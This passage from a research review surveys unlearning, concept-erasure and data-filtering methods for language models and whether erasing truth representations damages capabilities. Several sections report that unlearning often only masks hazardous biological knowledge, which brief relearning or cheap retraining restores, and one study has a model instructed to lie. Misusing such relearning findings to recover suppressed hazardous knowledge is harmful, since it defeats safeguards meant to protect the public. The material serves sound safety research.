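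Deeb and Roger then removed the usual limit on damage to retained abilities and strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, about what guessing would give. Retraining still restored much of the supposedly forgotten material. These results suggest that training masks knowledge because masking takes a smaller change to the parameters than erasure does. If masking happened only because erasure would harm retained abilities, these methods should have erased more once they no longer had to protect those abilities, but mostly they didn't.

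The results differed for one set of facts, random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught a model and then made it unlearn. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the ratio was below 35 percent. A model that had never learned the birth years scored at most 31 percent after the same retraining, so if the original model answered almost all the questions, these methods nearly erased the facts. Nothing else a model does depends on an invented person's birth year, so this is the kind of irrelevant truth that should be easy to erase. RMU's ratio was high even for these facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does.

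The researchers also checked that the test could detect knowledge known to be there. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining quickly brought it back to 83 percent. The test might still miss knowledge if a model hid each fact in a different part of the network. Researchers also can't use it on skills such as programming, because they can't divide a skill into independent facts.

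### Editing out a concept

Later methods are designed to find the unwanted knowledge and remove it directly. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called PISCES. The small neural network in each layer produces its output by adding up stored vectors in different amounts. PISCES breaks these vectors down with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to express vectors as combinations of simpler features. The researchers select features that are linked mainly to words about the target concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. They set those features to negative values in the vectors that contain them most strongly, then put the edited vectors back into the model.

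They removed 11 concepts, one at a time, from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. The table compares PISCES with RMU and with MEMIT, which edits individual facts. Each score is a percentage of the original model's score. All scores except MMLU are from open-ended questions.

| Model and method | Removed concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Removed concept after relearning |
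|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Gemma, RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma, MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Llama, PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |
| Llama, RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama, MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |

Before relearning, PISCES and RMU had both nearly eliminated the Llama model's correct answers about the concept, with the same small loss of performance elsewhere. After brief training on text about the concept, from which the researchers had removed the answers to the test questions, the RMU model regained nearly all its former accuracy and the PISCES model about two-thirds. In Gemma, the MEMIT model regained no more than the PISCES model, but MEMIT had reduced its MMLU score by over 40 percent.

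Every method in the table again harmed subjects similar to the target more than it harmed general knowledge. For Harry Potter, the similar subjects included *The Lord of the Rings* and Marvel. With PISCES, removing a concept tended to lower MMLU scores more when it required editing more features. Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the likely cause is the small error that the autoencoder makes each time it rebuilds a vector, though entanglement is another possible explanation.

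Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* that knowledge was surviving in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before they enter the first layer. Their method, EMBER, breaks down the embeddings of words that occur in text about the concept, finds features that those words share, and subtracts those features. They combined it with RMU, with CRISP, which trains a model to suppress features of a concept, and with their own editing method, SNMF. The results below are raw accuracies for the Llama model, averaged over 18 concepts, and are not comparable with the figures for PISCES. Every question had four options, so guessing would score 25 percent.

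| Method | Removed concept | Similar subjects | MMLU | Removed concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.4 | 92.4 | 65.0 | – |
| RMU | 22.8 | 78.0 | 62.2 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 47 |
| CRISP | 36.9 | 76.6 | 59.3 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9 | 79.2 | 60.4 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1 | 76.4 | 60.4 | 35 |

Adding EMBER to RMU made the removal much harder to reverse, raised accuracy on similar subjects, and left MMLU scores almost unchanged. The argument from capability would lead us to expect more thorough removal to do more damage. At least in this range, though, better targeting reduced the damage by more than the deeper removal added.

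After the most thorough combination, SNMF with EMBER, the model scored only 35 percent after relearning. Some of the 10 points above guessing could come from new learning on the retraining paragraphs, so this may be close to erasure. But the model also lost about a quarter of its above-chance knowledge of similar subjects and nearly 5 points on MMLU.

After Suslik and colleagues used this combination to remove Valentine's Day from the Llama model, the model could still describe the scent of a rose. But when asked to define romance, it wrote about a style of music, and when asked for a romantic film, it got stuck repeating itself. The words most specific to the concept tended to cause the worst failures, including with methods that did not change the embeddings.

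Suslik and colleagues also tried editing the matrix that converts a model's final vector into token probabilities, but even small changes severely degraded the model's writing. They think this is because the matrix contributes directly to every prediction, which makes the matrix a plausible example of the entanglement described in the second premise. They left it unedited, so it may still contain traces of the concept.

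### Where suppressed knowledge reappears

The probabilities a model gives to all possible answers must add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Li and colleagues studied where the probability goes, using TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. One of these fictional authors wrote in English. After training with negative preference optimisation, a gentler method related to gradient ascent, the probability score for the original sentence about her fell from 0.98 to 0.06. The model still answered correctly when asked what language she wrote in, replying, "She mainly writes in English."

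To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected answers that the original model considered likely, fairly likely and unlikely, and tracked their probabilities during unlearning. The likely answers, which were also the closest in meaning to the original answer, at first became more probable under both methods. Under gradient ascent their probability later collapsed along with the model's general ability to produce language, but under the gentler method it stayed high. Li and colleagues call this the squeezing effect. It is another reason for caution about a rise in loss on biology articles, because part of the rise could come from the model now giving a synonym more probability than the word in the article.

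As a remedy, they also trained the model against its own most confident alternative answers, which they call its beliefs, meaning likely outputs rather than internal states that track truth. They tested this on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, using a 7-billion-parameter model that originally scored 0.64 on biology, 0.45 on cybersecurity and 0.58 on MMLU. The better of their two versions reduced the first two scores to 0.26 and 0.27, almost the level of guessing, and left MMLU at 0.54. WGA produced similar drops on the hazardous questions but left MMLU at 0.48. Their method was therefore more selective, but multiple-choice scores measured before any attempt at relearning can't establish that the knowledge is gone.

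Some facts leak more readily than others. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) examined whether a fact's connections to other facts predict how readily it leaks. They drew graphs of the Harry Potter books and of Wikipedia articles on US senators, linking people, places and other entities that appeared together. They scored each question by the names in it, giving more weight to names close to the central figures. Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51.

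The effect on the correlation depended on the unlearning method. One method trained the models to replace specific answers with generic ones. This weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33, so better-connected facts were still more likely to leak. The other method, which combined gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the models' other outputs, reversed the correlation to between −0.14 and −0.25. Shah and colleagues conclude that the first method suppressed the answers while the second disrupted the structure that stored them, and that this disruption affected connected facts most because they share more parameters with the rest of the forget set.

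To test whether the connection was causal, they reworded questions to include more or fewer names, for example by replacing a pronoun with a character's name. The table shows the average share of correct answers before and after rewording.

| Rewording | Models trained on generic answers | Models trained with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the score | 11% → 69% | 13% → 4% |
| Lowers the score | 74% → 12% | 37% → 62% |

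The last figure is hard to reconcile with erasure, because if removing names from a question raises correct answers from 37 to 62 percent, the models must still have had many of those answers. Gradient ascent may have trained them to fail when a question contains many names from the forgotten subject, which would be masking. For models trained on generic answers, the added names may have served as hints. The experiment gives only indirect evidence about entanglement inside a network, because it changed the questions and not the models, and Shah and colleagues measured connections in the source texts.

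### Does the damage grow with the scope?

Li and colleagues provide a small test of the weak conclusion by removing 1, 5 or 10 percent of the invented authors from the same kinds of model. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model started with a score of 0.73 or 0.74 for general usefulness and fluency. Gradient ascent with a retain set reduced the score to 0.70, 0.62 and 0.55 as the share removed grew. Their own better version reduced it to 0.71, 0.70 and 0.71.

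The cruder method's result fits the prediction and the better method's does not, but neither is strong evidence. The larger removals also involved more thorough forgetting, and the facts about these authors were invented and added by fine-tuning, so little else in the model depended on them. A better test would remove knowledge of one virus, then all viruses, then all of biology from the same pretrained model, and continue each removal until relearning no longer restored the knowledge.

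### How far biology can stand in for truth

Truth has a far wider scope than any one field because it matters in every subject. Biology made up about 3.7 percent of the training text in the experiment with six models, and most of the remaining text could be predicted without it. If damage is greatest in the subjects closest to what a developer removes, then removing knowledge of what is true could do severe damage in almost every subject.

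Selective gradient masking also relied on labels that sorted articles into biology and other subjects. No such labels could separate the Wikipedia articles that involve truth from the rest. A developer who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of what is true could put true statements in the forget set, but the retain set would be full of true statements too. The objective would then push the model in opposite directions, and the easiest way to satisfy it might be to learn which statements were in which set.

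But something a model uses widely may still be easy to remove. A field consists of many separate facts, whereas a model might represent truth along a few directions in its activations, which a developer could delete with a much smaller edit. The model might then manage without those directions by using the facts themselves, so the damage would be smaller than truth's wide scope suggests.

The measure of entanglement doesn't carry over easily to truth either. Wybitul and colleagues compared the average activations of whole passages, which largely reflect their subject. Applied to true and false statements, the same measure would show how well a model distinguishes them. But the argument from capability depends on whether the structure that distinguishes them also helps the model predict and reason, which the measure would not show.

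## Removing the representation of truth itself

A researcher can test whether a model needs its representation of truth by deleting that representation from the model's activations and seeing what else gets worse. The deletion targets a property that statements on every subject share, rather than particular facts as unlearning does.

Researchers call this concept erasure. It makes a chosen property unreadable to some class of probes, usually linear ones.

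### Deleting directions

The simplest edit removes one direction. If x is a vector of activations and v is a direction of length 1, the edited vector is

x′ = x − (v·x)v,

which has no component along v. Researchers often take v from a linear probe. This rarely makes the property unreadable, because a new probe can usually find it again along another direction. In iterative nullspace projection (INLP), researchers therefore fit a probe, delete its direction, fit another probe to what remains, and continue until a new probe does no better than guessing.

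Each round can also delete useful information. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) used INLP to remove part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from single layers of BERT, an older language model. After 20 rounds they had deleted 360 of a layer's 768 dimensions, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

They also proved that a linear probe can beat guessing if and only if the average activation vector differs between classes. To hide truth from every linear probe, an edit must therefore make the average over true statements equal the average over false ones. The proof shows that a linear probe can never do better than it would if every statement's activations were replaced by the average for its class. When the averages are equal, those replacements are identical, so the probe can't use them to tell true statements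 from false ones.

INLP needs so many rounds because a probe's direction usually differs from the line that joins the two averages. Deleting that direction therefore removes only part of the difference between the averages.

Deleting the line between the averages would close the gap in one step, but it could change the activations more than necessary. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), the method that gives the paper its name, closes the gap with the smallest possible average squared change. Its formula is

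r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the average activation vector. W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the part that separates the classes, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

For example, suppose that true and false statements differ on average in only one of the numbers in the activations, and that this number has a correlation of 0.8 with a second number. Deletion would set the first number to its overall average. LEACE sets it to the best linear guess from the second number. A linear probe can't get any information about truth from this guess, but the guess stays close to the value that later layers would normally receive. The average squared change is 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 times as large as with deletion.

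LEACE deletes at most one fewer dimension than there are classes. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, it deleted 17 dimensions, while INLP deleted 360. Truth has two classes, so LEACE would delete one dimension.

An edit this small can do little harm to performance on other tasks. When Belrose and colleagues removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, linear classifiers could no longer identify the person's gender, but the accuracy of a classifier predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

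### What erasing part of speech costs

Erasing a property from one layer may achieve little if later layers can rebuild it. Belrose and colleagues therefore developed concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE at every layer. They fitted an eraser to the first layer's input, edited that input, ran the layer on it, and fitted the next eraser to the result. Each edit changes the activations in all later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model might miss some of the property when applied together.

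They removed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how well the models predicted text. As a control, they deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. They also tried an older method, SAL, which closes the gap between averages but ignores correlations between features. The table gives the loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better.

| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | Part of speech erased with LEACE | Part of speech erased with SAL |
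|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE increased the smallest LLaMA model's loss by 1.04 bits per byte. The model therefore gave the correct next four letters about one-eighteenth of the probability it gave them before, on a geometric average. Random erasure made almost no difference to any model except the smallest.

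With SAL, the same LLaMA model's loss rose by 2.55 bits per byte. A researcher who used only SAL would have overestimated the damage from removing part-of-speech information by a factor of about two and a half, even though both methods completely prevent linear probes from detecting that information.

The LEACE figures probably also overstate the damage from removing part-of-speech information. A model that ignored context and used each token's overall frequency as its probability would have a loss of 2.66 on the text used for the Pythia models. Three of those models did worse than this after LEACE. A model without part-of-speech information could still predict from frequencies, so at least 0.54 of the 2.58 extra bits for Pythia 12B were avoidable. Nobody retrained the edited models, so they could not learn to do this.

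A crude method can also point to the wrong part of a network. In the single-layer tests on BERT, INLP did the most harm at layer 6, while LEACE did little harm until layer 8 and the most at layer 11. Probes read part of speech best in earlier layers, so the layer where a probe works best may not be the one where the model depends most on the property. This matters for truth because researchers often use probes to choose where to intervene.

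These results support the second and third premises of the argument from capability. Part of speech takes up few dimensions, but a model uses it constantly, since grammar restricts which word can come next. Removing it ruined the models' predictions. A model may use truth much less often, however, so these results don't show how much damage erasing truth would do.

### Truth in recorded activations

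Two studies erased truth from activations and then checked what probes could still detect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used activations from models reading correct and incorrect answers to questions about common misconceptions. They used the same ranking score as Vicidomini, on which guessing gets 0.5. Across five models, ranging in size from GPT-2 to 7 billion parameters, the original scores were 0.80 to 0.97. The researchers then applied RLACE, which searches for the projection that most impairs the best linear probe, and the scores fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

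INLP reduced the scores only gradually, with the largest drop after it removed the first direction. As with part of speech, successful erasure depended on the method, and a researcher who stopped INLP early could have thought that truth was harder to erase than it was.

Cho and colleagues conclude that the deleted subspace is necessary for detecting correctness. This conclusion applies only to probes, because they did not measure whether the models answered worse after the deletion. In a separate test on Qwen2-7B, they pushed the activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote answers. The model's error rate went from 0.61 at one extreme to 0.52 at the other, while pushing along random or perpendicular directions changed it by less than one percentage point. So the model makes some use of the direction, but probably not much.

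Erasing the representation of truth for one set of questions may leave it readable in others. Cho and colleagues tested probes fitted to the misconception questions on HaluEval, a set of questions with supporting passages, and the probes scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe fitted to HaluEval scored 0.99, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the old one. Deleting only the first direction would therefore have left the second nearly untouched.

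Ying and colleagues tested this more systematically on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, in their work on general and domain-specific truth directions. They used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, such as logical truth, and then fitted new probes to the other kinds. Probes could no longer read the erased kind, but those trained on the other kinds still read them perfectly. Some of these probes stopped working on a third kind of truth, which had not been erased. This suggests that the kinds of truth share some structure, but each has enough of its own to remain readable without it.

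They also used a version of INLP on all the kinds of truth together and found, one after another, five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false well across the domains. After deleting the most general directions, they could still find directions that worked for a single domain. A model with so many directions might lose one with little harm. The third premise would then fail for that direction, though it could still hold for all of them together.

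### Erasing truth while a model answers

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) erased information about truth from LLaMA-2-70b-chat's activations while it labelled simple statements true or false. They instructed the model either to be honest or to lie. They used a form of LEACE that uses the correct answer for each statement to remove as much linearly readable information about truth as possible. They applied it to five neighbouring layers at a time, out of 80, and only at the last 15 tokens of each prompt.

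Erasing truth in most groups of layers had no noticeable effect on accuracy. The largest effects came from erasing it in layers 19 to 23 and 25 to 29. Campbell and colleagues had other evidence that these layers are important. Before about layer 23, many probes trained on the honest model also worked on the lying model, but in later layers some of them got as few as 10 percent of statements right. This suggests that the lying model first computes whether a statement is true and then reverses the result.

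Erasing truth before these layers may have failed to change the answers because the model had not yet computed it, or because the model could compute it again. Erasing truth after them may have been too late because the model had already computed its answer. Truth also remained readable at tokens outside the last 15, and later layers could have copied it from there.

Campbell and colleagues measured only the accuracy of the true/false answers. A model without access to truth has to do badly on that task, whatever else it can do. In unlearning terms, they tested the forget set but not the retain set.

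In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, which answered "Yes" or "No" to short statements about cities, chemical elements and animals. When they deleted a single truth direction at every layer and every token, at least 98.6 percent of the answers to true statements became wrong.

They also tested the deletion on 200 ordinary instructions, such as summarising or rewriting a text or doing basic mathematics. They compared each model's next-token probabilities with and without the deletion, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The averages for the four models they report were between 0.026 and 0.045, so the models responded almost as before.

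This is the best evidence so far that a truth direction can be deleted with little effect on a model's other behavior, but the method was designed to find such directions. The search favored directions that made the model answer "Yes" to false statements when added, made it answer "No" to true ones when deleted, and left its replies to ordinary instructions unchanged when deleted. Yu and colleagues also rejected any direction with a divergence above 0.1. Their result shows that some direction can control these yes-or-no answers with little effect on ordinary replies, but not how much capability the model would lose if everything it uses to represent truth were removed.

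The wrong answers don't look much like ignorance either. A model that could not tell true statements from false ones should say "No" equally often to both. Yu and colleagues report deletions only for true statements, so we don't know how the edited models would answer false ones. If they also said "No" to these, the direction may control how readily they say "Yes", but if they said "Yes", they could still tell the two apart.

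In two of the models, Yu and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, and deleting almost any mixture of the directions in a set also made the answers wrong. These directions may be several places where an edit can disrupt the same answer, rather than redundant representations of truth. If they were redundant, the model should still have answered correctly after losing one, by using the others.

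### Ablating truth and measuring general knowledge

In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring the harm to a model's other abilities. They modified the unlearning method RMU by replacing its random target directions with directions for particular concepts.

To find a truth direction, they fitted a linear probe to half of TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. They then trained the model on texts about biology and cybersecurity so that its activations h at one layer moved towards

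h − c(h·v)v,

where v is the truth direction and c controls the strength of the ablation. On Wikipedia text, they trained the model to keep its original activations. They did the same with directions for sentiment and for refusing requests, and with random directions as a control.

The truth ablation made the models less truthful. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions with one right answer, Zephyr-7B's accuracy fell from 39.0 to 26.1 percent and Mistral-7B's from 28.2 to 24.1 percent.

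The next table shows the effect on MMLU, which tests many academic subjects, and on WMDP, which tests the hazardous knowledge that the training was meant to remove. The extra loss on MMLU is the loss from ablating the concept minus the loss from ablating a random direction in the same set of runs.

| Model and concept | MMLU, original | MMLU, random direction ablated | MMLU, concept ablated | Extra loss on MMLU | WMDP, random direction ablated | WMDP, concept ablated |
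|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truth | 58.4 | 57.7 | 52.0 | 5.7 | 50.2 | 32.9 |
| Zephyr-7B, sentiment | 58.4 | 53.8 | 49.5 | 4.3 | 37.7 | 35.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, refusal | 58.4 | 57.6 | 54.2 | 3.4 | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| Mistral-7B, truth | 59.6 | 58.7 | 50.2 | 8.5 | 51.1 | 29.7 |
| Mistral-7B, sentiment | 59.6 | 56.2 | 45.5 | 10.7 | 44.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal | 63.8 | 63.4 | 55.1 | 8.3 | 57.5 | 38.4 |

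The harm from ablating truth doesn't seem to be specific to truth. Ablating truth reduced both models' general knowledge more than ablating a random direction did, which on its own would support the argument from capability. But ablating sentiment left both models with even lower MMLU scores. The random control also lost more in the sentiment runs than in the truth runs, so the settings apparently differed. Relative to the random controls in their own runs, ablating truth lowered scores more than ablating sentiment did in Zephyr, and less in Mistral.

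The drop in MMLU scores might not come from losing the concept of truth. MMLU includes questions on biology and computer security, so some of the lost points may reflect successful unlearning. The original WMDP scores were 54.4 for Zephyr and 55.7 for Mistral, so the models with a random direction ablated in the truth runs had lost little of the knowledge WMDP tests, while those with truth ablated had lost most of what they could.

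Dang and colleagues also tried adding a random direction to the activations instead of ablating one, and WMDP scores fell to 25.6 for Zephyr and 25.5 for Mistral. These models had forgotten more than the ones with truth ablated, but they kept higher MMLU scores, 55.9 and 53.6. The comparison is imperfect because adding and ablating are different edits, but it suggests that ablating a meaningful direction harms general knowledge more than forgetting the unwanted subjects would alone.

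A random direction is also a weak control. Dang and colleagues prove that in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any concept's direction. For the 4,096 dimensions of these two models, their bound gives a probability of about 99 percent that the cosine between the two is below 0.05. A concept's direction may carry far more of the variation in the activations than a random one, so deleting it would change the activations more even if the concept were useless to the model. A better control would delete random directions that account for as much variation. The same criticism applies to the random subspaces in the part-of-speech experiment.

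If the weak conclusion of the argument is right, erasing the general truth feature should do the most damage. These results don't support this prediction, because removing truth did not clearly do more damage than removing sentiment, but they don't refute it either. Sentiment is useful in a great deal of text, and Dang and colleagues ablated one truth direction, fitted to questions about misconceptions. Deleting a probe's direction also usually leaves a gap between the averages for true and false statements, so truth may have remained readable even at the layer they trained. They accept that their method may only mask knowledge.

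They also added or ablated the truth direction while the models answered questions, without any training. Stronger ablation made the models less truthful. As the edits got stronger, scores on MMLU and WMDP either stayed about the same or fell together. So a model can lose some truthfulness without an obvious loss of general knowledge, at least within part of the range they tested.

Knowledge tests may miss the damage that matters most to the argument. Dang and colleagues ablated a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that distinguishes prompts asking for step-by-step reasoning from plain ones. The model's MMLU score fell from 71.8 to 54.0, while its accuracy on arithmetic word problems with a step-by-step prompt fell from 36.4 to 1.3 percent. Their main results include no arithmetic scores for models with their representation of truth ablated, so a similar collapse in those models could have gone unnoticed.

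### How truth can survive erasure

Linear erasure hides a property only from linear probes. Suppose two of the numbers in a model's activations are each either +1 or −1, with both values equally common, and a statement is true when the two numbers match. Each number averages 0 over true statements and 0 over false ones, so a linear probe can only guess. But their product is +1 for every true statement and −1 for every false one. The small neural network in each layer can compute an equivalent of this product, so the model could still use truth after an edit had hidden it from every linear probe.

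Some evidence suggests that real models store most of the readable information about truth in a simpler way. Cho and colleagues found that measuring the distance to the average correct answer and the average incorrect one worked about as well as a trained probe. In Qwen2-7B, letting the two classes have different shapes as well as different averages raised the score only from 0.910 to 0.921. However, they made this comparison before any erasure, when a nonlinear copy of the same information would have added nothing to the score. Such a copy could survive the removal of the linear one, and researchers would have to fit nonlinear probes after the erasure to look for it.

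Failing to find a representation of truth wouldn't prove that it was gone. Belrose and colleagues note that methods for erasing a property from one type of nonlinear probe have tended to fail against other types. They suspect that no practical method can hide a property from every nonlinear probe while keeping the activations useful, unless researchers know in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the property in encrypted form.

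A model may also recompute what an edit removes, as it can with any redundant truth. If a researcher edits layer 20 to delete the information that "Paris is in France" is true, layer 21 still receives information about Paris and France, and its parameters may still store the connection between them. The model might use these to work out again that the statement is true.

Erasing the representation of truth at every layer makes it harder for a model to recompute the truth, but not impossible. If the edit comes only at the start of each layer, attention can recompute the truth within the layer, and in many models the small neural network that follows can use it before the next edit. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by also deleting their direction between these two steps. But deleting one direction can't prevent a model from recomputing the truth along another.

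A small loss of capability after erasure could therefore mean that the model does not need its representation of truth, or that it recovered the same information from elsewhere. Researchers can partly separate these explanations by fitting new probes to the later layers of the edited model. If the probes can read truth there again, the experiment has not measured how the model performs without that information.

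### Erasing truth everywhere

None of these experiments erased the representation of truth throughout a large model and then measured how well the model reasoned. Yu and colleagues edited every layer, but they deleted one direction at a time and chose directions whose removal spared other tasks. Dang and colleagues measured general knowledge, but trained their models to ablate one direction at a single layer. Campbell and colleagues used a stronger erasure method on a few layers and measured only true/false answers.

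The method of the part-of-speech experiment is hard to apply to truth. Belrose and colleagues used software to label the part of speech of every word in about 4 million tokens of text, but no software can reliably label truth. Many tokens also come partway through a sentence, before there is a claim to label. Ordinary LEACE needs labels only during fitting, so researchers could fit an eraser to complete statements already known to be true or false and then apply it to all text. But truth directions vary with the subject and form of the statement, so an eraser fitted to a narrow set of statements would leave much of the truth readable in other statements.

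A convincing experiment would need true and false statements from many domains, including negated ones. The researchers would scrub the representation of truth from each layer in order, then use new linear and nonlinear probes to check that it had not returned. They would compare the effects with those of scrubbing sentiment and of deleting random directions that carry as much variation. They would also test the models on long problems where one unnoticed error makes the final answer wrong, since a model that can't recognise a false intermediate step should have the most trouble there.

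The researchers would also have to decide whether to retrain the scrubbed model. Without retraining, some of the damage would come from activations unlike those the later layers were trained on, as happened when scrubbed Pythia models predicted text less accurately than word frequencies alone would. With retraining, the model could adapt, but it might also learn to represent truth in a nonlinear form that the erasers don't remove. If its reasoning recovered, the researchers could use new probes to check whether it had rebuilt a representation of truth. Finding one would suggest that the model needs it to reason well. If no probe could find one in any form, that would be strong evidence against the argument.

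## Never learning the truth in the first place

The models in the experiments so far had already learned what researchers tried to remove. A developer could instead keep the knowledge out of the training text. The argument from capability doesn't directly cover this case, because a model that never had a belief has nothing to mask or erase. But if a model can be ignorant of a field and still do well at everything else, then the ignorance itself does little harm to its other abilities. Any wider damage from removing the same field from a trained model would have to come from the way it was removed.

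### Leaving a field out of the training text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, which was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final stage. To keep the number of training tokens equal across models, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining documents twice.

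The researchers then tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, leaving out its biology topics, and their common sense and reading comprehension with three other benchmarks. They observed no loss from filtering. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about biological threats when the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options. But the models were fairly weak. O'Brien and colleagues trained them only until the unfiltered one answered half of the biology questions in WMDP correctly, compared with a quarter by guessing, so the tests might not have revealed damage to more advanced abilities.

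Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters ignorant of medicine while preserving their knowledge of biology. After the stricter form of token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Token filtering lowered scores on two medical exams to about chance and slightly lowered biology scores, but it did not affect scores in other sciences or non-scientific subjects.

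Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found a similar separation in models trained on proteins instead of text. These models learn to fill in missing amino acids, the units that make up a protein. At 650 million parameters, models trained without viral proteins assigned the correct amino acid in viral proteins about two-thirds of the probability that an unfiltered model did. On other proteins the difference was less than 1 percent. Increasing the size from 8 million to 3 billion parameters improved predictions about mutations in non-viral proteins equally with or without the filter. For viral proteins, the filtered models improved only 36 percent as much as the unfiltered ones. Most of the effect came from one family, the retroviruses, and filtering barely changed predictions about mutations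 in influenza's family.

### Confining a field to a part that developers can delete

Selective gradient masking stores a model's knowledge of one field in a reserved part of the network. It improves on the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024) and was designed for cases where labels miss some of the unwanted text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) used selective gradient masking to train a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia, then deleted the part reserved for biology. They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data, one with a weak filter that removed biology articles and one with a strict filter that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

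The table gives each loss of performance as a share of training computation. For example, 7 percent means that an ordinary model trained with 7 percent less computation would have done equally well. The last column gives the number of training steps each model needed to once again predict biology as well as the ordinary model.

| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on adjacent subjects | Loss on general knowledge | Steps to relearn biology |
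|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU, applied after training | – | – | – | 50 |

The filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge because their training used the same total computation to cover fewer subjects. Masking had a small penalty on general knowledge, which Shilov and colleagues put at 5 percent in one place and 6 percent in another. But the masked model knew less biology than either filtered model and more about adjacent subjects than the strictly filtered one.

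The weak filter's 7 percent is the most informative figure for the argument. The model trained with that filter was given every article on medicine and chemistry that the ordinary model was given, and had slightly more training on them, yet it predicted these subjects a little worse. So biology articles teach a model a little about neighbouring subjects, but not about history or geography.

Masking is less affected by missed labels than filtering is. In a separate experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left up to 40 percent of the Spanish text unlabelled, the model learned no more from it than an ordinary model would from a fiftieth as much Spanish text.

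*Memorization Sinks* (2025) found that a related method reduced performance more. Masking made a model worse than a standard one even before anyone deleted the reserved neurons, apparently because some neurons need to be trained on all the text. In that experiment, every sequence trained either the reserved neurons or the others. Shilov and colleagues let 90 percent of the non-biology articles train the whole network, which may be why their model's performance fell less.

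### How ignorance differs from masking

A relearning test needs a baseline model that never learned the subject. After RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations on unwanted subjects, was used on a Wikipedia model's biology, the model relearned the subject in 50 steps. A model that had never read a biology article took 325. If RMU had erased the knowledge, the two should have taken about as long. RMU probably masked it instead, which would help explain why Wybitul and colleagues found that RMU removed biology from similar models with very little damage to other subjects. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, undoing RMU likewise took one-thirteenth as many tokens as undoing the stricter token filtering.

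O'Brien and colleagues found an even clearer difference when they trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. Models that had learned about biological threats and then had that knowledge suppressed quickly recovered it, while the filtered models did not. Text about unrelated subjects could hardly have taught the first group the answers, so those models must still have had the knowledge.

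Anyone who has the missing text can still teach a model what it never learned, at little cost. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about biological threats, while existing safeguards added after training usually fail within several hundred steps. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the longer training run would cost less than $100, and restoring their own largest protein model's performance on viral proteins cost at most about $80. The text may be harder to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

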